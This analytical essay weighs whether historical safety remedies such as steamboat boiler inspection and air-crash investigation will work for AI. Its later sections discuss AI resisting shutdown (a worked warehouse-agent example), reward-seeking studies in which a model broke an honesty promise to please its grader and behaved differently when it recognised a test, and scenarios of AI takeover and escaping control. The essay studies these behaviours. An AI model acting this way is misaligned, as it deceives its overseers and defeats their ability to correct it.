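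### Steamboat boilers

Robert Fulton's *Clermont* became the first commercially successful American steamer in 1807, and within five years a steamboat reached New Orleans. Later riverboats carried rows of high-pressure boilers with iron walls a quarter of an inch thick. In the early decades, the main drive shaft powered the pump that fed water to the boilers, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning at each landing to avoid having to raise steam again. With the pump stopped, the water level fell, and the fire overheated and weakened the exposed metal. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi explain in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994) that this is why most explosions happened at or near a dock.

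Steamboat engineers, some with only three months' training, knew that low water in a boiler was dangerous but not why. One popular theory was that the water split into oxygen and hydrogen and the hydrogen exploded. After the *Helen McGregor* blew up near Memphis in 1830, killing about 60 people, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Its researchers burst test boilers in a quarry and disproved the hydrogen theory. But only 500 copies of their report existed outside the institute's journal, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

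On April 25, 1838, all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at once near Cincinnati. The captain had wanted to protect the boat's reputation as the fastest on the water, according to White's *Blood and Steam* (2019). White counts 81 dead, an official history by Voulgaris, *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*, gives 136, and Langlois and colleagues give 151. Explosions on two other steamers that spring each killed more than 100 people. In July, Congress passed the first federal safety law.

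The 1838 U.S. steamboat law was a poor one, mainly because of how inspectors were paid. Congress barred anyone with a stake in making engines or boilers from becoming an inspector, but the inspectors' only income was a five-dollar fee from the boat's owner for each inspection. The law also set no standard for boilers to meet. Many inspections were hasty or fraudulent, and even an honest inspector could learn little by looking at a boiler. The law treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

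Congress tried again in 1852 after more disasters. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the new law. Voulgaris gives a similar toll for the whole period from 1847 to 1852, which fits the estimated death rates better. Under the new law, the government paid inspectors and let them license engineers and pilots. Each boat needed a safety valve in a locked case so that nobody could tamper with it to gain speed. According to a marginal note in the act, officials also had to refuse papers to any passenger steamer that did not comply.

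Its most important provision was probably an annual test. Inspectors filled each boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Because water hardly compresses, a weak boiler would crack and leak instead of exploding, so inspectors could find dangerous boilers without killing anyone.

The table shows averages of the yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi and the Ohio. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

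| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1833–37, before the first law | 22.5 | 221 |
| 1839–43, after the first law | 10.1 | 83 |
| 1848–52, before the second law | 8.2 | 105 |
| 1853–60, after the second law | 2.3 | 28 |

Deaths per mile fell by 63 percent after the 1838 law and by 74 percent after the 1852 law, but travel had already been getting safer. After allowing for that trend and for the age and crowding of the boats, Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect from the 1838 law and a large one from the 1852 law. Between 1853 and 1860, boilers exploded at a little over a third of the rate expected from the earlier pattern. Explosions on the western rivers killed about 180 people a year in the five years to 1852 and about 72 a year afterwards, although traffic grew by half.

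John G. Burke's "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966), the classic account, describes an unregulated industry that fails until the public and the experts force Congress to act. Langlois and colleagues give the regulators less credit. Just before 1852, owners were adopting separate pumps, called "doctors", that kept water flowing to the boilers while a boat stood still, and in 1849 the Commissioner of Patents had issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's findings. They suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. Their own statistics point to a larger role for the 1852 law, because its estimated effect vanished when they moved the turning point back to 1848 or 1850. But they had only 36 yearly observations, and the pumps and the inspectors arrived at nearly the same time, which makes their effects hard to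 separate.

The 1852 law covered only passenger steamers, and a captain could ignore it. When the *Sultana* exploded in 1865, it was carrying more than 2,400 people against a legal limit of 376, and its captain had rushed the repair of a damaged boiler. Congress extended inspection to nearly all steam vessels in 1871, 64 years after the *Clermont*. In 1904 the *General Slocum* burned in New York's East River, killing more than 1,000 people, a month after passing inspection. Safer boilers did not reduce other dangers, such as collisions, which caused 308 of the 474 steamboat deaths that Scientific American counted in 1860. The loss of one ship on Lake Michigan accounted for 300 of those 308.

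### Liners, airliners and reactors

The *Titanic* had lifeboat places for about half the people aboard, which was legal. British rules set the number of boats by tonnage, but the scale stopped at 10,000 tons and the ship was more than four times as large. Regulators had written a sensible rule for smaller ships and hadn't updated it.

Governments responded quickly to the sinking of the *Titanic*. In January 1914, a conference in London agreed on the first international convention for safety of life at sea, which dealt with lifeboats, watertight compartments and radio. The First World War kept the convention from taking full effect. In July 1915, the excursion steamer *Eastland* rolled over in Chicago and 812 people died. The historian George Hilton later argued that lifeboats and rafts added because of the *Titanic* had helped make the *Eastland* top-heavy.

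Commercial aviation has the best record of any of these industries. Airlines had roughly six fatal accidents per million flights in 1970 and about 0.5 in 2019. In 2024, Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and Jan Reig Torra calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022.

Much of that improvement came from investigating crashes. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other. Investigators raised wreckage from the seabed, then put another Comet in a water tank and pressurized its cabin repeatedly until the metal cracked from fatigue. Manufacturers have designed against that kind of failure ever since. Regulators can still be slow to act on a first warning. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, but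 regulators grounded the model only after a second crash killed 157 people in March 2019. The same flight-control software had pushed the plane's nose down in both crashes.

Nuclear power has had far fewer accidents to learn from. American operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants within nine months of Three Mile Island, and operators around the world set up a similar one after Chernobyl. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power, because a country that neglects reactor safety mostly harms itself. Fallout can still reach other countries, however. Workers at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres from Chernobyl detected fallout before Moscow had admitted to an accident.

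Accidents have made nuclear weapons safer too. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and the United States then stopped flying armed bombers on routine alert. But the main danger is that someone will use the weapons on purpose, and there has been no series of small nuclear wars for safety engineers to learn from.

### When people learn from accidents, and when they don't

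The successful cases shared six conditions, though none of them met every one perfectly.

- *Local*: the harm fell mainly on the place or industry that had allowed it, which gave people there a reason to act.
- *Visible*: people noticed the harm when it happened.
- *Attributable*: investigators could trace it to a particular machine, decision or owner.
- *Repeated*: similar accidents happened often enough to reveal a pattern, and to show whether a fix had worked.
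- *Survivable*: the people and institutions needed to respond were still there afterwards.
- *Slow adoption*: rules caught up before most of society depended on the technology.

"Slow" is a relative term here, since travel on the western rivers grew about 55-fold between 1825 and 1860, and an effective law still came only 45 years after the first successful steamboat. How visible a danger is also depends on more than the number of deaths. Around 1850, boiler explosions killed people at about the same rate per mile as American cars did in the mid-1940s, though the car figures count vehicle-miles, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. White argues that boilers became the first federally regulated industrial hazard because their victims died suddenly and at random, and that Americans hadn't changed their minds about regulation in general.

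Most of the harm from leaded petrol was hard to see and hard to attribute. It went on sale in 1923, and the next year five workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery became delirious and died. Those deaths had an obvious cause, and the makers suspended sales for about a year. Lead from exhaust pipes also lowered children's intelligence and contributed to heart disease among the wider public, but this was much harder to see, and no family could trace an illness to a particular car. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in 2021. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that ending its use prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year. If that is even roughly right, leaded petrol killed people on the scale of a global catastrophe, though it never caused a single event of that size.

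The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer did worldwide harm that nobody could see, but governments acted much faster. Chemists warned about the chemicals in 1974, British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed a treaty to limit them in 1987. The evidence came from measurements rather than wreckage, and relatively few companies made the chemicals. So people can sometimes deal with a harm that isn't local, as long as someone is measuring it.

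Narayanan and Kapoor themselves cite social media as a failure. A carmaker's reputation suffers at once when its brakes fail, but researchers still disagree about how much social media feeds contribute to teenage depression. Companies competed to make their feeds more compelling, and regulators were slow to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

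### The case for AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the old remedies to work mainly because they think AI will spread slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They distinguish *invention*, the development of new methods such as large language models, from *innovation*, the development of products that use those methods. *Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the spread of its use through society, which may require new laws and new ways of working. Invention can be very fast, but the later steps depend on people and organizations. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of AI's benefits and risks come from its use.

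Their historical model is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little to raise factory productivity. The gains came after owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

Safety concerns further slow the adoption of AI. "AI as Normal Technology" lists about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about people, such as which defendants will reoffend, and finds that most rely on simple, decades-old methods. Caution is sensible, as hospitals learned from a tool that the software company Epic sold to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting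 what doctors already knew. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not let them learn through trial and error that risked crashes.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat accidents as a familiar problem. They think the companies that build and use AI should have the main duty to prevent them, with regulation where the market gives too little incentive. After the Flash Crash of 2010, for instance, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control capable systems without approving every action, using existing tools such as audits, automatic shutdowns and limits on what a program can access.

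Companies also raced to cut corners on safety in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, because owners could leave others to bear the harm. Rules that made the owners pay for it ended those races, and Narayanan and Kapoor think self-driving cars show the same thing happening with AI. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and was closed by its owner, and Uber sold its self-driving unit. A few companies make a small sample, but Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation, that regulators could see the crashes and take away permission to drive, is plausible.

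They admit several exceptions. AI might be so valuable that competitors ignore the usual penalties. One company's agent might control nearly every consumer device, so that its failure would destroy data everywhere before the company went out of business. A system might escape and copy itself. They treat this as misalignment and call it a speculative risk, meaning one that may turn out to be zero. They also leave out military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and unusual pressures. That is a large omission in an assessment of catastrophic risk, since the nuclear race they contrast with civilian nuclear power was a military one.

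Slow adoption also protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to trust a diagnostic model, but someone planning an attack can use a model without anyone's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor propose defending against the later steps of an attack, for example by screening orders for dangerous biological materials. They argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than it is an internet risk. Their response is convincing if AI mostly repeats what a determined person could already find, but much weaker if, as Gates believes, AI lets a small group do what once only a state could do.

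Some readers took "normal" to mean unimpressive. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that the word means neither mundane nor predictable. They also warned that people who adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. Their argument is about how fast society changes, so one model's shortcomings do little to support it.

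In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organization. They chart views of AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and its effects. Many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics score high only on the first, while people who want technology to fit existing professions and institutions score high only on the second. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously. For example, they agree that clinical trials will hold back new drugs however fast AI finds them, but they also ask how trials could safely become quicker.

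The central claim from 2025, that people and organizations change slowly, remains, but the tone is more urgent. According to the 2025 essay, AI was more likely to take over AI research gradually than in one sudden leap. Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure how close AI is to improving itself. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had produced. Kapoor and colleagues also say that institutions need serious reform and that resilience is the most neglected defence. The claim about remedies is therefore less reassuring, because much of the remedy has yet to be built.

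### The six conditions applied to AI in 2026

AI has too many uses to pass or fail as a whole, so the table gives examples on both sides.

| Condition | Where AI meets it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Local | A self-driving car hits a pedestrian | Many products rely on one model and share its flaws |
| Visible | Crashes, outages, stolen data | Small errors in thousands of hiring or loan decisions |
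| Attributable | A car with a recorded log of its actions | A fraudulent email that a person or a model could have written |
| Repeated | Everyday mistakes, in very large numbers | A failure that kills thousands, which has no precedent |
| Survivable | Every AI failure so far | An engineered pandemic of the size Gates fears |
| Slow adoption | Most hours of paid work | Consumer use, and parts of critical infrastructure |

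The evidence on adoption is the most mixed. More than a billion people now use AI, but as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, that number is weak evidence of how much they depend on it. They cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. A follow-up a year later put the figures at about 55 percent and nearly 6 percent. Adoption was quick compared with electricity's, but most work was still done without AI.

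Critical infrastructure matters more for large accidents, and there the 2025 essay's prediction of slow adoption looks doubtful. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that AI is becoming essential to running the American power grid, transport systems and communications networks, and that its use is spreading faster than the safeguards. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which has exposed them to cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in when something fails. They want safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

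Legislators have moved faster on AI than they did on steamboats. California passed SB 53 less than three years after the public release of ChatGPT, while Congress took 31 years after the *Clermont* to pass even the weak law of 1838. But SB 53 looks more like that law than the law of 1852, because companies write their own safety frameworks and the act sets no test that a model must pass before release. Such a test would be hard to write. Boiler inspectors knew that pressure burst boilers, so they could raise it by half and see whether the boiler held. AI evaluators have many tests, but no single quantity they can use as inspectors used pressure.

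### Whether the successes are a fair sample

Arguments like this one cite airliners and steamboats because they became safer. Anyone who chooses examples that way will conclude that technologies usually become safe. Bartrip (1980), in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, observes that historians also prefer to study reforms that succeeded. He studied one that failed. Britain never introduced regular state inspection of boilers on land, though insurers and private associations inspected many of them. In the United States, boilers were still exploding about once a day in 1897, 45 years after the steamboat law.

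A fairer sample would cover technologies that became common at about the same time, whether or not they were later made safe. For the 1920s, these would include airliners, cars, leaded petrol, asbestos and machine-made cigarettes. Flying became extremely safe. Cars became much safer per mile, but road crashes still kill about 1.2 million people a year. Leaded petrol remained in use for nearly a century. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos at work and about seven million to tobacco. Even this sample could not include a technology that had killed everyone, because nobody would be left to study it.

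The list shows that "the old remedies worked" is too broad a premise. It does not refute the remedy claim, since nobody disputes that inspectors and investigators saved lives on steamboats and airliners. But the remedies worked best on sudden accidents that left wreckage and an owner to question. When harm built up over years in people who could not tell what was making them ill, the remedies worked slowly, sometimes after millions of deaths.

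## Checking what AI adds that earlier machines lacked

Steamboat inspectors could test a boiler at the dock and learn how it would behave on the river, because a boiler behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. Some AI systems behave differently in what looks like a test, and people who think AI is different in kind from earlier technology cite this as support. They also point out that AI systems can make plans, run as many copies, do many types of work and help build their successors.

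A difference of degree can still be large, like the difference between a puddle and a flood. A practical test for telling degree from kind is whether an old safeguard still works when people apply more of it. The difference is one of degree if the safeguard works, and one of kind if it fails.

### Planning, copying and generality

Engineers have long built machines that choose actions to reach a goal. A guided missile corrects its course, and a chess computer looks many moves ahead. The nearest precedents for plans that last months and span many fields are corporations and armies, which can pursue an aim that few of their members would have chosen. Audits, chains of command and spending limits restrain them, though imperfectly.

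An AI agent carries out a plan by repeatedly assessing the situation, taking a step and observing the result. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that permission to act is separate from reliability, so a company can let an agent carry on while its errors accumulate. Audits and spending limits work on agents too, so this is a difference of degree. But people have fewer chances to object to an agent's plan. A company's plan passes through many people, any of whom may refuse, resign or call a journalist, whereas a single AI system can draw up a plan and carry it out.

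Copying has precedents in pathogens and computer worms. In January 2003 the Slammer worm at first doubled about every eight and a half seconds, and within ten minutes it had infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers. A large AI model would spread far more slowly, because it needs specialized chips and takes up hundreds of gigabytes, around a billion times Slammer's 376 bytes. But a copy of a capable model can do skilled work, while a copy of Slammer could only look for more computers to infect. Sienicki and Sienicki contrast copying a model with educating human experts one at a time, though they warn that many copies may coordinate badly. Repairing flaws and disconnecting infected machines would help against AI models as well as worms, so copying too is a difference of degree.

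Electricity is the usual precedent for AI's generality. It runs lamps, drills and incubators, but someone had to design each of those devices. Computers were more general, because one machine could do different jobs with different programs. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of computing as a ladder on which each rung reduces the effort of getting a machine to do something new. Large language models are the latest rung, and a new task may now take just a sentence of instructions.

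Scott Alexander and colleagues replied to that essay in 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They think generality lets AI bypass the institutions that slowed earlier technologies. A hospital had to buy and install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can type a question into a chatbot. They cite one study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. In their view, the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious. Like other counts of users, these surveys don't measure how much people depend on AI, but they do show that doctors can adopt it quickly even when their hospitals are slow to.

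Approving a machine for its intended use is much more laborious when the machine is a general AI model. A regulator can approve a braking system for stopping a car, but a general model has no single job to approve it for. Sienicki and Sienicki add that tests of a model with one set of tools and permissions may leave important questions open about the same model with another set. Testing each use still works, but there are many more uses to test, so the difference from earlier machines is one of degree.

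### Why a capable system might resist correction

No earlier machine worked out for itself how to stop people from correcting it. The Conficker worm of 2008 blocked access to security companies' websites, but people had programmed it to do so. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, but without foresight. Companies lobby against rules that would restrain them, but companies consist of people. Most of the safeguards that worked on steamboats and airliners assume that a machine won't interfere with its own inspection or repair. A machine that did so on its own initiative would therefore be fundamentally different from earlier ones.

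Some researchers expect this of highly capable AI, for the following reasons.

1. The system has a goal, and it chooses actions by how much it expects them to advance that goal.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power or access, and harder to reach after a shutdown or a change of goal.
3. A capable enough system can work this out.
4. It will therefore try to gain resources and keep running, unless something else in its goals or circumstances outweighs the advantage.

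Philosophers call such aims *instrumental*, because the system pursues them as a means to something else. The argument doesn't require the system to be conscious or to dislike anyone.

Suppose a company tells an agent to keep a warehouse stocked for a year, and the staff then decide to switch the agent off tonight. It has a 90 percent chance of meeting the target if it stays on and no chance if it is switched off. If it tries to block the shutdown, it has an even chance of succeeding. Judged only by the stock target, resisting is better than obeying, because it gives the agent a 45 percent chance of meeting the target instead of none.

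In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result for a class of idealized environments. In a simple case of this kind, an agent can bring about any of nine outcomes if it stays on, but only one other outcome if it is switched off. If its goal is equally likely to rank any of the ten outcomes highest, staying on is best for nine out of ten goals.

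Real developers don't pick goals at random, however, and the argument can fail at several points. The goal may be short-term. An agent told to restock the shelves by six o'clock loses nothing if the staff switch it off at seven. The goal may also include accepting correction. If the warehouse agent values compliance at 0.5, it does better by obeying, though making an AI system value compliance reliably is a large part of the unsolved problem of alignment. Or the system may see the advantage of staying on but be unable to act on it, since being able to describe an action doesn't give a system the permissions to perform it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore conclude only that more control might help a system reach its goal, not that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

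The argument also assumes that the system pursues a steady goal in the first place, and that is something researchers can partly test.

### Incoherent accidents or a steady wrong goal

When a model does something its developers didn't want, it may be pursuing the wrong goal consistently, or it may simply be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each there is. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

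error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too heavy. Variance is the part that changes, as when the scale gives a different reading each time. The researchers divided variance by total error to get a measure they call *error-incoherence*, which runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when all of its error is variance. Steady pursuit of a wrong goal should show up as bias.

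They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about safety-related behaviour. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which might have explained the result, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about as accurate.

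Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were equally or less coherent, though that last trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it steadily.

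These results modestly favour the continuity argument. They suggest that AI failures will often look like industrial accidents, as Hägele and colleagues put it, rather than the acts of a determined opponent. But incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while total error falls. If one model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a better model has 1 and 3, incoherence rises from 40 to 75 percent even though both kinds of error fall. The models also date from 2025, and developers have ways to reduce variance. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, variance was inversely proportional to group size. Averaging is hard to apply to an agent acting in the world, because the agent usually can't undo an action and try again.

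A bigger limitation is that the tasks had correct answers, and the researchers believed the models' training had rewarded roughly the right things. They say that if training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could dominate as models grow more capable.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied a case of that kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as both lead to the same behaviour, nobody can tell from that behaviour which one the model has learned.

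The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and style guides in which the grader wanted one thing and OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite, and trained a copy of the model on them. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Any difference in how the two copies then behaved showed whose wishes the model followed. The researchers first tried this on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. In a test on short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

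They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
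|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the late stage, whether the model kept its word depended largely on what it believed about its grader. Harmless preferences, such as for single or double quotation marks, showed the same upward trend when averaged over 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied between evaluations.

This is moderate evidence for a break. The gap grew almost fivefold during training, and the model consistently chose what it thought the grader wanted, even when it acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning. But OpenAI didn't release these versions, and safety training might have changed them. Pleasing a grader is also very different from resisting a shutdown, and it has a human precedent in schools that teach to the test.

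The two studies are compatible. Hägele and colleagues measured mistakes where the reward roughly matched what people wanted, while Højmark and colleagues measured choices after making the two conflict. A model could easily be erratic on hard problems and still consistently try to please its grader.

### One chance, or many small tests

Reward-seeking bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's main reply to fears of misalignment. In a well-known thought experiment, a company tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI takes over the world's resources. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nobody would give a system that much access before it had proved reliable in less important work. They imagine sending a robot to the shop for paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge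 of a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that reinforcement learning is notorious for such behaviour when it pursues a single objective over a long period. An agent trained this way to race a boat learned to circle endlessly, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. They expect such agents to be more useless than dangerous in the real world.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that small tests can't show whether methods for controlling AI will work on a system strong enough to overpower people. People can experiment safely only on weaker systems, but their methods must work on the first system that is strong enough. Engineers can ordinarily learn from a failed first design, but if these methods fail, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares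 compare AI with a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs after launch, though they argue that a failure with AI would kill everyone.

Their conclusion needs three further assumptions. The strong system must have a reason to act against people, which the instrumental argument is meant to supply. The weaker systems must not reveal the flaw, and the first serious attempt must be likely to succeed.

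Narayanan and Kapoor's reply works well for over-literal systems, because their literalness shows up in small tasks. It works much less well for a system that behaves properly because it expects someone to grade it, since that system would keep passing small tests. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models recognizing a test of reward-seeking and choosing the answer that looked better. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 decided that a conflict between the user's wishes and the grader's was a test, and wrote the code the user would want. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they show that this happens but not how often.

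Narayanan and Kapoor did anticipate deception. They call it an engineering problem and say that defenders have an advantage because they can examine a system's internal workings. Some evidence supports this. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was taking account of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. AI inspectors may be able to build a tool for detecting what a model does not disclose, which boiler inspectors did not need.

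The weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case is probably the assumption that people will get only one chance. Many human coups fail because the plotters overestimate their strength or lose their nerve. An AI system could also try to seize power too early or carry out its plan badly, particularly if long plans make models more erratic, as the hot mess results suggest. A failed attempt would give people a warning. They would have only one chance if the first system to try were also competent enough to succeed, and neither side has shown whether that is likely.

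The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring, restricted access and similar controls are valuable while AI is near human ability, because they gain time, but it doesn't expect controls alone to hold against much more capable systems. Its writers say that a good password stops ordinary criminals, but anyone facing Israel's intelligence service needs a different kind of protection, and however good its computer security, the CIA still has to worry that its own staff might be Russian spies. They therefore want developers to make sure that the system isn't an adversary in the first place. The analogy applies only if AI becomes that capable, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. They predict, for example, that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

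Alexander and colleagues reply that there is no reason to think the best humans so far mark the limit of what is possible. They also object to Narayanan and Kapoor calling catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. They recall that in early March 2020, some people dismissed the coronavirus because its spread beyond China depended on unproven assumptions. The example is a fair warning against treating uncertainty as safety, but it doesn't show how great the danger from AI is.

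### AI that helps to build AI

Alexander and colleagues say their deepest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about self-improvement. They expect AI to speed up AI research, which would produce better AI that speeds up the research further, until the systems are far more capable than people.

Tools have long helped to make better tools. Around 1800 the English engineer Henry Maudslay built a lathe that cut screws accurately enough to be used in even more accurate lathes. Programmers have used compilers, which translate code into instructions a computer can run, to compile improved versions of those compilers. People supplied the ideas for these improvements, but AI can now supply some of the ideas. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combined suggestions from language models with automatic tests, and in 2025 it improved some of the software and hardware used to train AI. Sienicki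 and Sienicki point out that this falls well short of successive systems independently redesigning and improving themselves.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Alexander and colleagues forecast continuous change rather than a sudden leap, but they point out that continuous change can still be dangerously fast. The two groups therefore disagree about speed, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published two sets of measurements in November 2026.

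One of them concerns the length of task that AI can complete. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, mostly in software. They found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

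The growth rate appears more reliable than the estimates in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid part of METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the true figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. With growth this fast, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, who finish sooner, and this possible bias remains untested.

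Models did worse on work that called for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he wasn't surprised. So the task-length results strongly favour Alexander and colleagues on work a computer can check, and give Narayanan and Kapoor some support on work it can't. The results provide little direct evidence about danger, since a system can finish a week's programming without having any goals its users don't share.

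METR's other study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), bears more directly on self-improvement. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR reached this figure after the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models.

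The main measurement, a score that combines results from many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its rivals tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

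METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of that 0.9 increase and other causes for about 0.2. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain. Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

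Even so, this is the best evidence yet that the feedback loop has begun. It favours Alexander and colleagues, but roughly doubling the speed at one company, though a large effect, is not the runaway growth they forecast. The important question is whether the acceleration will feed on itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if it does, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

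Sienicki and Sienicki list several places where bottlenecks could appear, including experiments, chip production and budgets. Suppose AI did three-fifths of the work of developing a model instantly, and the rest, such as waiting for training runs to finish, took as long as before. Development would go two and a half times as fast, and no improvement in the automated part could make it go any faster. A researcher who wants to know whether the loop will run away should therefore look at the slowest remaining step and whether AI could speed that up too, which would raise the limit.

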